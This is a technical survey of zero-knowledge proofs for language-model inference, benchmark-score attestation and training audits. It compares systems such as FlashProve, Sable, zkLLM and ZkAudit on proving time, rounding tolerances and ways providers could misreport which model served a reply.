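FlashProve's optional policy accepts tokens other than the model's top choice, within chosen limits. A valid proof then shows that the committed integer model scored the text and that the tokens fell within those limits. It does not show how the provider generated the text, as Ticong points out. Almost any language model would continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", so a cheaper model's answer would pass too. The policy is more informative when replies are long and unusual and the limits are strict, but strict limits also reject more replies from honest providers. Anyone relying on such a proof therefore needs to know the limits and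 how often replies from other models pass.

A provider might instead attach exact proofs only to the replies that happen to match. Customers would then often get no proof. Song also identifies a privacy problem, because whether a proof appears depends on the model's hidden values, and someone who sends enough requests can learn about those values from the missing proofs.

### Serving the integer version

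If customers receive the integer version's own replies, the mismatch disappears and the proof can be exact for every token. Batching doesn't change the replies, because *Sable*'s serving software calculates each reply in a batch exactly as it would alone. But the provider has to replace its serving software and accept some loss of quality.

*Sable* measured this loss on three models by comparing each model's integer version, which feeds 8-bit numbers into the matrix products, with the 16-bit floating-point original. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

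| Model | Positions with the same top token | Change in perplexity | Change on MMLU | Change on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | +8.3% | −1.4 points | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | +6.6% | −1.4 points | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | +1.9% | −1.6 points | −1.4 points |

The increases in perplexity are larger than the 0.1% to 1% reported for zkLLM and zkGPT, which use more precise integers. A customer who needs proofs may accept a loss of one or two benchmark points, but ordinary 8-bit versions of the same models mostly lost less than half a point. More precise integers would recover some of the quality. For Qwen2.5-32B, using 12 bits instead of 8 for attention queries and keys would close 37% of the perplexity gap. *Sable*'s cost model predicts that this would increase proving time by 30% at 4,096 tokens and by 68% at 16,384.

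The integer version can also behave differently in ways that a score doesn't show. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a chatty step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the 16-bit version and 324 for an ordinary 8-bit version. The change isn't peculiar to proofs, but a developer that switches to an integer version should repeat its tests on that version.

Some inputs could also push a value in *Sable*'s model out of its allowed range. The model then has no defined output, and the prover must stop. This did not happen at any of the roughly 297,000 positions tested on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

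### Proving that each operation stayed within a rounding tolerance

Song's FlashProve-Next leaves the floating-point model in place and proves that its errors are no larger than rounding can explain. The provider commits in advance to an error limit for each kind of operation, which Song calls a "rounding contract". The proof then works as follows:

1. The model writes its reply as usual, while the software records the inputs and outputs of its matrix products, attention steps and other blocks of computation.
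2. When the reply is finished, the prover commits to the whole record.
3. A random challenge selects some blocks and some generated tokens.
4. For each selected block, the prover calculates a reference result from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output is close enough.
5. For each selected token, it recalculates the scores and shows that the sampling rule could have produced that token.

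Adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 with three significant digits shows what "close enough" means. The exact answer is 100.8. Near 100, each addition can introduce a rounding error of up to 0.5, so two additions allow an error of up to 1. The verifier therefore accepts 100 and 101, which come from adding the numbers in different orders, but rejects 102. Each check starts from the inputs the model actually used, so errors from earlier layers don't accumulate.

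The limit has to depend on the size of the numbers going in, so a fixed percentage would not work. If a model adds 100 and 0.4 and then subtracts 100, the exact answer is 0.4, but three-digit arithmetic gives 0, an error of 100%. Song therefore commits to a second matrix, derived from the absolute values of the weights, and uses it to calculate a separate limit for each output.

Rounding can also change which token a random draw selects. In the example with weights 8, 3 and 1, the draw landed on 8, right at the border between the first two tokens, so slightly different scores could have changed the selection. The verifier accepts any token that a model within the limits could have chosen. In one simulation with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and fairly large score errors, this left an average of 2.6 acceptable tokens per step. A provider with the sampling key can choose among them. To keep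 this freedom small, Song requires the scores in 32-bit precision.

Proving every block would take too long, so Song uses random spot checks, with 105 for each of three groups: the computation on the input, the computation for the generated tokens, and the choice of each token. If at least half of a group is wrong, the probability that all 105 checks miss the errors is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A cheating prover who makes 2⁶⁴ private attempts has about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success, just below Song's limit of 2⁻⁴⁰.

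That guarantee applies only once half of the group is wrong. It would not rule out a reply in which the provider had changed 499 of 1,000 tokens. Spot checks would probably catch so many changes, but Song doesn't guarantee it, and a single altered word could easily slip through. A lower threshold needs more checks:

| Share that must be wrong for the guarantee to apply | Checks per reply | Proving work compared with the default |
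|---|---|---|
| 50% (default) | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

The default works well for detecting a provider that runs a different model for a whole reply, because nearly all the blocks would then be wrong. It works poorly for a court or regulator that needs to know whether a particular sentence came from the model. An exact proof of the integer version would establish that.

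In Song's tests, the error limits rejected none of about 1.85 million honest matrix blocks across five models. The stricter number formats slowed generation by 1% to 3%, and the latest recording software slowed the whole service by 1% to 13%, depending on context length and the number of simultaneous requests. Proving a Qwen3-0.6B reply with all 315 checks took 3,878 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as generating it. A newer version took 570 seconds, or 103 times the generation time, but it used a faster graphics card and only 153 checks, with a weaker error bound. Song suggests proving a random 1% of replies, which would roughly double the total computing time and leave customers without proof for the other 99%.

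Song's preprint is unreviewed. Qwen3-0.6B is the largest model for which Song has proved a whole reply with a full set of checks. A test on a 4-billion-parameter model used six checks. The design plausibly addresses the mismatch, but other researchers still need to test the error limits on larger models and different hardware.

### Hidden prompts, reasoning and tool results

A chatbot often processes more than the customer's message. The provider may add a secret system prompt, the model may write hidden reasoning before its answer, and a tool such as a search engine may supply text. All of this text affects the model's scores, so the prover has to include it in the computation.

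*Sable* requires the customer to see the full sequence of tokens. If the provider adds a hidden prompt, the proof is for a different input and the customer's check fails. *Sable* also lets one proof cover several requests, but the verifier must see the prompts for all of them, so a provider shouldn't combine requests from different customers.

Zero-knowledge proofs can keep part of the input secret, and *NanoZK* has an option to hide all of it. Song applies the idea to a complete chatbot. Each proof shows that the committed system prompt was in the right place in the text, so the customer can tell that the prompt hasn't changed without learning what it contains.

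| Part of the text | What the proof can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | the model read the committed prompt | that the instructions are fair or harmless |
| Hidden reasoning | enough of the tokens follow the sampling rule | that the model reasoned thoroughly |
| Tool result | the model read this text | that the tool returned it, or that it is true |
| Earlier turns | the conversation continues from the committed history | that the provider hasn't split off another version, unless the customer keeps the latest record |

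Hidden reasoning tokens stay secret but count as generated tokens, and the public claim includes the number of them that the service reports. Song tested a reply with 116 reasoning tokens and 10 visible ones. The default threshold is weak here because it tolerates violations in up to half of a group's tokens, and all the generated tokens belong to the same group. The visible tokens are only 8% of the 126, so the reply would stay within the threshold even if all ten broke the sampling rule. Song splits the computation into separate groups for the input and the generated text to avoid a similar problem, and a separate group for visible tokens would help here too.

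Many services show a summary of the reasoning, often written by another model. A proof about the main model doesn't cover that summary. The provider would need a second commitment and a second proof for the model that wrote it.

If the customer runs the tool, they know its result and can compare it with the text in the claim. If the provider runs it, the result can be part of the secret witness, and the proof shows only that the model continued correctly from that text. The provider could invent a search result and still produce a valid proof. Ruling this out would require evidence from outside the model, such as the search engine's signature on the text it returned.

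## Proving a benchmark score

A benchmark score is an average of grades. To prove one, the developer has to prove the model's answer to every question, the grade of each answer and the average itself. In the notation of the first section, the claim becomes:

> The prover knows weights *W* such that Com(*W*) = *C*. On the questions in the dataset with hash *D*, the model *A* with weights *W* gives answers whose average grade under the rule *g* is *s*.

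For example, the two-weight model with the weights (3, 5) could take a benchmark of four questions:

| Input | Reference answer | Model's output | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 26 | 26 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 1 |

The score is 75%. If the claim didn't include *D*, the developer could drop the third question and prove a score of 100%. If it didn't include *g*, the developer could accept any output within 1 of the reference answer and again prove 100%. For a language model, the claim also has to specify the wording around each question, any worked examples in the prompt, the maximum length of the answer and the rule for choosing tokens, including the random seed. Otherwise, the developer could try many combinations of these and prove the best result.

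### From a model file to an evaluation attestation

South and colleagues built their evaluation attestations with EZKL, the toolkit that translates networks into Halo2 circuits. The process works like this:

1. The developer exports the trained model to ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. EZKL turns it into a circuit that also calculates the hash of the weights, H(*W*). It produces a large proving key, which the developer keeps, and a small verification key for everyone else.
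2. The developer chooses a dataset and runs the model on it in the ordinary way.
3. The developer rounds each input and output to the circuit's integers and makes a proof for each pair. Every proof contains H(*W*).
4. The developer packages the proofs with the verification key and publishes them.

Anyone can then verify the proofs, check that they all contain the same H(*W*) and that the inputs match the dataset, and calculate the score. Any website can host the package. South and colleagues recommend that others keep copies, which would stop a developer from quietly replacing it.

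Rounding can change an output by a few percent, so South and colleagues advise developers to calibrate the circuit repeatedly on the benchmark's own test set before starting the slow proving step. This avoids spending days proving a bad integer version of the model. But it also lets the developer choose the scales that score best, so calibrating on other questions would be safer.

The developer can combine the proofs in three ways:

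| Package | What the public sees | Extra proving |
|---|---|---|
| Separate proofs in one file | every output | none |
| One proof that all the others are valid | every output | checking each proof inside a circuit |
| One proof of the score | only the score | checking each proof, and grading, inside a circuit |

A file of separate proofs takes the least work, and outsiders can use it to calculate other statistics. South and colleagues describe a facial recognition system whose high overall accuracy hides much better results for white and male faces. With the individual outputs, an auditor could find this gap even if the developer had published only the average. However, competitors can also train a copycat model on those outputs. A proof of the score alone prevents this, but outsiders have to check the code that calculates the score, and the developer has to make another proof for each new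 statistic. Publishing accuracy for each relevant group along with the total would be a reasonable compromise.

### The models they tested

South and colleagues ran their first experiments with a 10-core processor and one terabyte of memory, and their final ones on a similar cloud machine. The figures below are for a single inference.

| Model | Weights | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size | Proving key |
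|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 kB | 0.7 MB |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 26 kB | 276 MB |
| Multilayer perceptron | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 kB | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 kB | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of language model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 kB | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
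| nanoGPT (a small transformer) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

South and colleagues found that the main limit on model size was the prover's need to hold the proving key in memory. Proving time depends on the number of operations rather than the number of weights, so nanoGPT took longer than the image generator despite having fewer weights. South and colleagues describe proving time as growing roughly linearly with the number of constraints, but nanoGPT has 4.7 times as many constraints as the image generator and took 20 times as long. Halo2 rounds up to the next power of two, which probably explains part of the difference.

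The method is already practical for very small models. At 0.3 seconds per proof, proving the multilayer perceptron's results on all 10,000 MNIST test images would take about 50 minutes. South and colleagues put the whole attestation at under 100 megabytes, but 10,000 proofs of 21 kilobytes each would take up 210 megabytes, so they must have compressed the proofs or used fewer images.

The transformer results are much less encouraging. South and colleagues ran nanoGPT on a sample of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and proved each generated token separately. Each proof took 46 minutes, so proving a 100-token answer would take more than three days on one machine. The proofs can run in parallel, and proving a single pass over the finished answer, as in the previous section, would avoid most of the repeated work. But the nanoGPT model has only about 1/500 as many weights as the small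 GPT-2, so the experiment shows only that the pipeline works for transformers.

### Checking a later answer

An attestation is of little use to customers if the developer then serves another model. South and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In their example, a company fine-tunes a model for safety, publishes the good results, and then serves the version without the fine-tuning because it performs better on other tasks.

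Their remedy is to let a customer who received the answer *y** to the input *x** challenge the provider to prove that the attested model gives *y** on *x**. The provider makes the proof with the same weights and proving key as before, and the customer checks that the proof contains the same H(*W*) as the attestation. An auditor can do the same with its own inputs, as in *NanoZK*. A challenge after the answer is more useful than a scheduled test, because the provider doesn't know in advance which answers it will have to prove. However, the provider must record enough to reproduce the answer, including any random seed, or it could fail the challenge even if it was honest.

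Each successful challenge covers one answer, so customers need to make enough of them to catch occasional false answers. If the provider serves false answers 5% of the time, the chance that 72 random challenges all miss them is 0.95⁷², or about 2.5%. In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Kang and colleagues calculate that 366 checks are enough if 1% of answers are false. For their smallest image classifier, these checks cost an estimated $61. Google's commercial image service charged $1,500 for a million predictions at the time, so checking them would add 4% to the price if Google's model took no more work to prove than this classifier.

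Someone has to pay for the challenges. In Kang and colleagues' scheme, the customer and the provider both put deposits in escrow. The provider loses its deposit if it can't prove a contested answer, and the customer pays for the proof if the answer was correct. South and colleagues suggest rewarding customers who expose a false answer. If a proof costs *c* and a challenge has a probability *p* of exposing a false answer, a reward of *c*/*p* covers the customer's costs on average.

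### Exact answers and second models as graders

If the developer publishes the model's answers, the grading can take place outside the proof, and anyone can repeat it. If the answers stay secret, the prover has to include the grading in the circuit. An exact match is easy to prove. Let *d* be the difference between the output and the reference answer. The prover supplies the grade *g* and a helper number *e*, and proves two equations:

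> *g* = 1 − *d* · *e* and *d* · *g* = 0

If the answer is correct, *d* is 0 and the first equation forces *g* to be 1. If it is wrong, the second equation forces *g* to be 0, and the prover satisfies the first by setting *e* to 1/*d*. For the third question in the example, *d* is −1, so *e* is −1 and *g* is 0. The prover then adds up the grades and reveals only the total, 3.

This suits multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, where the answer can be a single token. Mathematics problems need a rule for finding the final answer in a longer text and for deciding whether "0.5" and "1/2" match. The developer has to fix this rule in advance and express it as a circuit. HumanEval is harder still, because graders run the generated program on test cases. To keep the program secret, the prover would have to prove that the model generated the program's tokens in the right order and that the program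 produced the right results when run.

For essays, advice and other open-ended answers, evaluators often use a second language model as a judge. Its grade depends on its own weights and prompt, so the claim needs a second commitment *C*ⱼ, and the developer has to prove a second inference for every answer:

> The judge with weights *V*, where Com(*V*) = *C*ⱼ, reads the question and the answer *y* and gives the grade *g*.

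If *y* is secret, the prover must also show that the judge received the same *y* that the model under test produced. The judge has to process the question, the answer and its grading instructions, so a large judge could take longer to prove than the model under test. Using an open judge and publishing the answers removes the need for these proofs, because anyone can rerun the judge if its software gives reproducible results.

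If the judge is another company's closed model, that company has to make the proof, because only it has the weights, and it will see the answers it grades. In either arrangement, the developer should commit to the judge and its instructions before seeing the grades. Otherwise, it could try several judges and report the most generous grades. The proof shows which judge gave the grades but not whether that judge grades well.

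### Private benchmarks

Evaluators sometimes keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them. The claim then contains only the dataset's hash, and the questions and reference answers become part of the witness. The prover calculates the hash inside the proof, preferably with a function such as Poseidon.

South and colleagues point out that a score on a private benchmark is uninformative by itself. A developer can always create a dataset on which its model scores 100% by running the model on any questions and recording its outputs as the reference answers. For example, the two-weight model gets every question right if the reference answer to (0, 1) is 5. The proof would be valid and would contain the dataset's correct hash, even though the dataset is worthless.

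The hash lets people compare models fairly without seeing the questions, because two models with scores for the same hash answered the same questions. South and colleagues suggest that a company could use this to show progress from one model to the next. The company could still have written questions that favour its newer model, so a dataset from an independent body would be more convincing. That body could publish the hash in advance, prove facts about the dataset in separate zkSNARKs, and release the questions once they are no longer in use.

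The evaluator can hide the questions from the public but not from the developer, which needs them as well as the weights to make the proof. After one test, the developer could train its next model on them. Multi-party computation would let the two sides run the model without revealing the weights or the questions to each other. But according to Kang and colleagues, versions that withstand cheating can require 550 gigabytes of communication for a single example, even on toy datasets. Until this improves, evaluators will need new questions for each round of testing or must accept that the old ones are no longer secret.

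### Committing before the questions are known

Because the developer will see the questions, it must fix the weights first. Otherwise it could fine-tune the model on the test set and then commit to the result, and every proof would be valid. Kang and colleagues' protocol for proving accuracy to a customer puts the steps in the right order:

1. The provider commits to the architecture and the weights. The customer publishes a hash of the test set.
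2. Both pay a deposit of twice what it cost to collect the test set, plus a fee for the escrow service.
3. The customer sends the test set to the provider. The provider can run the model on it and withdraw if it wishes, in which case the customer pays for the inference.
4. The provider sends the model's outputs and the proofs.
5. If the model reaches the agreed accuracy, the customer pays twice the cost of the proofs. If it doesn't, the customer receives the provider's deposit.

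The customer's hash prevents the customer from replacing the questions with harder ones after the provider has committed. The option to withdraw in step 3 protects the provider from a test set with wrong reference answers, but it also lets a provider with a poor model leave before anyone sees a failing score. In a later version of the paper, Kang and colleagues have customers avoid any provider that fails more than 1% of the time, so the scheme needs a public record of withdrawals. Each provider also has to put up a large stake for each model, which makes it expensive to start again under a new name.

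The review *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) concludes that this protocol resists the data-forging attacks the review describes but gives no formal guarantee about accuracy on data outside the test set. Such a guarantee requires an assumption about how the customer chose the questions.

### Proving a random subset

Proving every answer in a large benchmark may take too long. The developer can instead prove the answers to a random subset and use the score on the subset as an estimate of the score on the whole benchmark. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error. If *N* questions are drawn at random, *s* is the score on them and *μ* is the score on the full benchmark, then

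> P(|*s* − *μ*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2 · exp(−2*Nε*²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be 0.05. With 400 questions:

> 2 · exp(−800*ε*²) = 0.05
>
> 800*ε*² = ln 40 = 3.689
>
> *ε* = √0.00461 = 0.068

The margin is therefore ±6.8 points. If the model gets 70% on the subset, its score on the full benchmark is between 63.2% and 76.8% with at least 95% confidence. For a benchmark of 10,000 questions, proving the subset score takes 4% of the work of proving the full score. The usual standard-error approximation would give a narrower margin, about ±4.5 points for a score of 70%, but Hoeffding's bound holds for any score and any number of questions.

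The margin shrinks slowly as the subset grows:

| Questions proved | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points |
| 400 | ±6.8 points |
| 1,600 | ±3.4 points |
| 6,400 | ±1.7 points |

A margin of ±1 point would take more than 18,000 questions, so for a benchmark of 10,000 it would be easier to prove them all, which would also remove sampling error. Kang and colleagues use a one-sided version of the bound, because a customer only minds if the true accuracy is lower than promised. (Their formula has *N* in the wrong place, but their numbers fit the correct formula.) They need 600 examples for a margin of 5 points and 14,979 for 1 point. For their smallest image classifier, they estimated costs of $100 and $2,495, and lowered these estimates to $64 and $1,591 in the later version.

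The calculation works only if the draw is independent of the weights and outside the developer's control. A developer who knew the 400 questions before committing could train the model to answer just those. If a hash of the commitment determined the questions, the developer could keep changing the salt in private until it got a favorable draw, as with the Fiat–Shamir transform. For a model with a true score of 70%, the best of 1,000 draws would typically give a score about 7 points too high. The draw should therefore also depend on a random number that an auditor or a public source releases after the commitment.

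The same 400 proofs can give a much tighter result if the developer first runs the model on all 10,000 questions and commits to every answer. The developer must use the integer version of the model for this. It then proves that the total score follows from the committed answers, which takes little work, and only afterward learns which 400 answers it has to prove. If 75 of the 10,000 answers were false, the chance that all 400 checks would miss them is about 5%. If every check succeeds, an auditor can be 95% confident that the score is less than 0.75 points too high, compared with a margin of 6.8 points for the plain subset. Running the model on the other 9,600 questions adds little time because inference is much faster than proving.

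### Proving a loss on text that an auditor chooses

*zkLLMPoT* applies the commit-first order to language models and produces a single number. The auditor first chooses what to measure and which values are acceptable. The trainer then commits to the weights, and the auditor sends its text sequences only after that commitment. Finally, the trainer proves the value that the committed model gets on those sequences.

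By default, this value is the model's *loss*, which measures how much probability the model gives to each actual next token. If it gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The average loss converts directly into perplexity. One pass over each sequence is enough, as with a finished reply. With a small change at the end of the circuit, the auditor can make other measurements, such as comparing the loss on text about two groups of people or checking for a suspiciously low loss on a document that may have been in the training data.

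The published timings are fast:

| | Models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | Model with 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | 138–206 s | roughly half an hour |
| Proving one sequence of 512 tokens | 41–59 s | 131 s |
| Verifying | under 0.5 s | under 0.5 s |

The proofs for the smaller models take up 17 to 20 megabytes. All the proving ran on one graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory. These times are estimates, since none of them comes from a complete proof about a real model. The team benchmarked the main operations of a transformer separately, using synthetic numbers in tensors of the right size, and added up the results, weighted by how often each model uses each operation. For some operations it estimated the time from measurements at other sizes. The totals are plausible, but they leave out any operation that the benchmarks didn't cover,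 and nobody has used the system to certify a model's loss on real text.

Loss also differs from a benchmark score. A model can have a low loss on medical papers because it has learned their vocabulary and style, yet still answer medical questions incorrectly. Loss is more useful for multiple-choice questions, where an auditor can compare the losses of the possible answers.

*zkLLMPoT* proves nothing about how the trainer produced the weights, although its name stands for a proof of training. This makes the paper's main comparison misleading, because it reports that its proof takes less time than older systems need to prove one training step of a much smaller model.

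### Audits that also cover the training data

Some claims about a model depend on its training data. A copyright holder may want to know whether a developer trained on their pictures, and an evaluator may want to know whether the training data contained the benchmark's questions. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) proposes ZkAudit, a two-stage system for answering such questions.

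In the first stage, the developer commits to every training example and to the final weights, and proves that training on those examples produced those weights. A public source of random numbers determines the order of the examples, so the developer can't manipulate the result by choosing the order. For each training step, the proof covers the forward pass through the network, the backward pass that calculates how to change the weights, and the change itself. In the second stage, an auditor sends the developer a function *F* of the data and the weights. The developer calculates *F*, publishes the result and proves that it used the committed data and weights. *F* could be a benchmark score or a search for the benchmark's questions in the training data.

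Training needs more precise numbers than inference, because each step changes the weights only slightly and coarse rounding would erase the change. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore use a scale of up to 2¹⁵. At that scale, proving one training step on a single image took 328 seconds for a full-size MobileNet v2, compared with 47.5 seconds at 2¹². The proofs were about 9 kilobytes and took 10 milliseconds to verify. On three image datasets, models trained in this integer arithmetic were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate than models trained in floating point.

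The system's estimated costs vary widely with the type of audit:

| Audit | Data | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Did the recommender rank an item lower than it should? (within 5 points) | film ratings | $0.42 |
| The same question (within 1 point) | film ratings | $10.59 |
| Do any training images resemble a copyrighted one? | 1,020 flower pictures | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change with different training inputs? | film ratings | $8,456 |

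The last audit is expensive because the developer has to train the model twice and prove both runs. The others are cheap, but their costs don't include the first stage. For image classifiers, that stage cost at least $282 for a model within one percentage point of floating-point accuracy. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the training but estimated the cost of proving it, rather than proving a whole run.

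Later systems have extended proofs of training to language models, but only for fine-tuning. According to *ReplayAudit* (2026), *VeriLoRA*'s developers report that it takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step, so a run of 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours. These methods are too slow to prove the original training of a large language model, which requires far more computation.

A training proof may also cover less of the data than an auditor needs. ZkAudit lets the developer start from a public pre-trained model without committing to the data used to train it. A copyright audit of the 1,020 flower pictures would therefore miss a picture used only in pre-training. The similarity check compares lists of numbers that a feature extractor computes from the pictures, so it can also miss a copy that someone has altered enough to produce a very different list. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues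 add that ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training set before the developer commits to it.

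## Model sizes and proving costs demonstrated so far

The speed of the prover limits which models a developer can evaluate with these proofs, and published speeds have risen quickly. In 2024, Sun and colleagues proved a pass through a model with 13 billion weights at about 2.5 tokens per second. In November 2026, Anthropic reported about 110 tokens per second for a model with 400 billion weights. Each team used a single graphics card.

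The table covers language models. Results from before 2025 are marked as history, and a dash means a missing figure.

| Date | System | Model and parameters | Hardware | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Time to verify | Weights hidden? | Code public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (history) | ZKML | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core processor | one pass | 4,026 s | 7.8 kB | 12.1 s | yes | yes |
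| 2024 (history) | zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | one A100 | one pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 s | 188 kB | 3.95 s | yes | yes |
| 2025 | zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core processor | one pass over a short text | 21.8 s | 101 kB | 0.35 s | if the prover adds masks | – |
| 2025 | ZK-DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | – | segments, merged into one proof | – | same for any depth | – | yes | – |
| 2026 | NanoZK | transformer blocks up to width 128 | machine with 64 GB of memory | single blocks | – | under 4 kB per piece | – | yes | – |
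| 2026 | DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | – | whole reply | 174 tokens per minute (GPT-2), 86 (Gemma 3) | – | 1–3.7 s | yes | yes |
| 2026 | Sable | Qwen3, 32 billion | graphics card | 4,096 tokens, including whole replies | 121.8 s | about 135 MB | – | no | – |
| 2026 | FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | graphics card | random checks on a whole reply | 570 s (153 checks), 3,878 s (315 checks) | – | – | yes | – |
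| 2026 | VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | – | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | – | – | – | – |
| August 2026 | Attestable | a model other than Maverick | one H100 | – | 53–77 tokens per second | – | – | – | no |
| 2 November 2026 | FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (17 billion active) | one H100, 24 processor cores | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens, one generated token checked in each | 221 s for all 24 | 18.78 MB per request | 17 s | yes | yes |

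These figures are self-reported except for ZKML's, which Qu and colleagues measured while testing their own competing system, and VerInf's, which comes from Anthropic. zkLLM, zkGPT and DeepProve appear at peer-reviewed security conferences, but reviewers seldom rerun benchmarks. Public code is a better safeguard because other researchers can repeat the measurements.

### GPT-2 as a common test

The earliest provers handled models much smaller than GPT-2. Kang and colleagues estimated in 2022 that 366 checks of their smallest image classifier would cost $61, or about 17 cents per proof. In January 2023 Cao and colleagues at Modulus Labs compared the time and memory that six proof systems, including Halo2, Plonky2 and zkCNN, needed for multilayer perceptrons of increasing size and depth. They used the results to argue for building a custom prover.

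GPT-2 then became the usual test model. Qu and colleagues made the most useful comparison on it, because they ran several systems themselves. On a server with a 16-core processor and 200 gigabytes of memory, ZKML took 67 minutes and zkGPT took 21.8 seconds, which is 185 times faster.

Without its two main optimisations, zkGPT took 52.3 seconds on the same 32 threads, which was already 77 times faster than ZKML. Qu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the sumcheck design, which avoids the slow Fourier transforms that Halo2 uses to convert columns into polynomials. The two optimisations, merging neighbouring rounding steps and rearranging the circuit for parallel work, gave the remaining factor of 2.4. On 16 cores, going from one thread to 32 cut the unoptimised time from 319.6 to 52.3 seconds, only a factor of 6.

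Interactive systems had been the fastest option for some time, but they exchange a lot of data. Qu and colleagues measured a time of 112 seconds and 2.24 gigabytes of communication for an interactive system by Lu and colleagues. Sending that much data over the test's 500-megabit-per-second connection takes about 36 seconds. An interactive proof also convinces only the verifier who took part, so a developer can't publish it as an attestation.

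zkLLM proved GPT-2 in 15.8 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, while zkGPT needed 21.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. Qu and colleagues note that the A100 can do 30 times as many operations per second and conclude that zkGPT would very likely be faster on the same hardware. But the A100's figure is for low-precision floating-point arithmetic in circuits built for neural networks, and a prover calculating with 254-bit integers can't use most of that capacity. The conclusion may still be right, but confirming it would require running zkGPT on a graphics card.

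zkGPT's time of 21.8 seconds may be for a proof that doesn't completely hide the weights, because Qu and colleagues write only that the prover *can* add masking polynomials to make the protocol zero-knowledge. Masking usually adds only a little work to a sumcheck, so adding it probably wouldn't change the ranking.

### The first models with billions of weights

Sun and colleagues tested zkLLM on models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, each time with 2,048 tokens of web text. The prover ran on one A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory and needed 23 gigabytes for the largest model. Proving took 73.9 seconds for the smallest model and 803 seconds for the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. A model with about 100 times as many weights therefore took only about 11 times as long to prove.

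Proving time grows more slowly than the number of weights, partly because larger matrices keep a graphics card busier. It is also partly because lookups take much of the time, and their number depends on the network's width and depth, which grow more slowly than the number of weights. A time measured on GPT-2 therefore can't be scaled up in proportion to model size. Scaling zkLLM's result for the smallest model this way would predict more than two hours for Llama 2, instead of 13 minutes.

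Proving time depends just as much on the length of the text. The smallest model in this test is almost exactly as large as GPT-2, which zkLLM proved in 15.8 seconds in Qu and colleagues' test. Their matrix benchmarks used 32 tokens. If they also ran zkLLM on 32 tokens, this test used 64 times as many tokens but took less than 5 times as long, because the prover processes the weights only once for the whole text.

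Hardware and software versions also affect the results. Sun and colleagues needed 620 seconds to prove inference for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while a 2026 re-measurement recorded 388 seconds. The proof size and verification time were the same, at 183 kilobytes and 2.4 seconds, which suggests that the protocol had not changed.

Sun and colleagues also reported that zkLLM was about 50 times faster than ZKML. But ZKML ran out of memory on models with more than 1.5 billion weights, so for those they compared zkLLM with an estimate of how long ZKML would have taken.

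ZK-DeepSeek, the recursive design from *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, is based on a larger model than any other in the table. Its translation of that model shows that recursion can express every type of layer in such a model, but this is much weaker evidence of practicality than a timed proof of a complete request. The timings in *NanoZK* for blocks as wide as GPT-2's are projections, so they are also weaker evidence than a timed proof.

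### Whole replies with DeepProve

DeepProve proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Gailly and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Lagrange Labs, describe this as 20 to 60 times faster than the state of the art. This seems inconsistent with the table, where zkLLM proved 2,048 tokens of a model the size of GPT-2 in 73.9 seconds, or about 1,660 tokens per minute.

The two figures probably differ because they count different things. zkLLM's proof covers a single pass over an existing text of 2,048 tokens. DeepProve's tokens are part of a generated reply, and a prover that handles generated tokens one at a time has to repeat the whole pass for each. At 21.8 seconds per pass, zkGPT would prove 2.75 generated tokens per minute, while DeepProve proves 174, which is 63 times as many. If Gailly and colleagues compared the systems this way, most of the speedup could come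 from proving the finished reply in one pass rather than from faster cryptography.

DeepProve runs at 1,855 tokens per minute when the work is spread over several machines, about 11 times its single-machine speed for GPT-2. This shortens the wait for a proof, but it lowers the cost per token only if the work uses fewer than 11 machines of the same kind.

According to the project's README, Llama 2 also works, and proving time grows more slowly than model size. That growth rate can't hold indefinitely for a dense model, because the prover has to read every weight at least once. The claim is plausible for small models, where zkLLM's proving times follow the same pattern, or if it means that proving time grows more slowly than the number of multiplications.

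### FlashProve's measurements

FlashProve is the only system in the table with published code and detailed timings for a model of several hundred billion parameters. Anthropic's team used a four-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick published by a third party, Infobae reports. The test machine had 24 processor cores and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each request contained 1,024 tokens, the most that FlashProve accepts.

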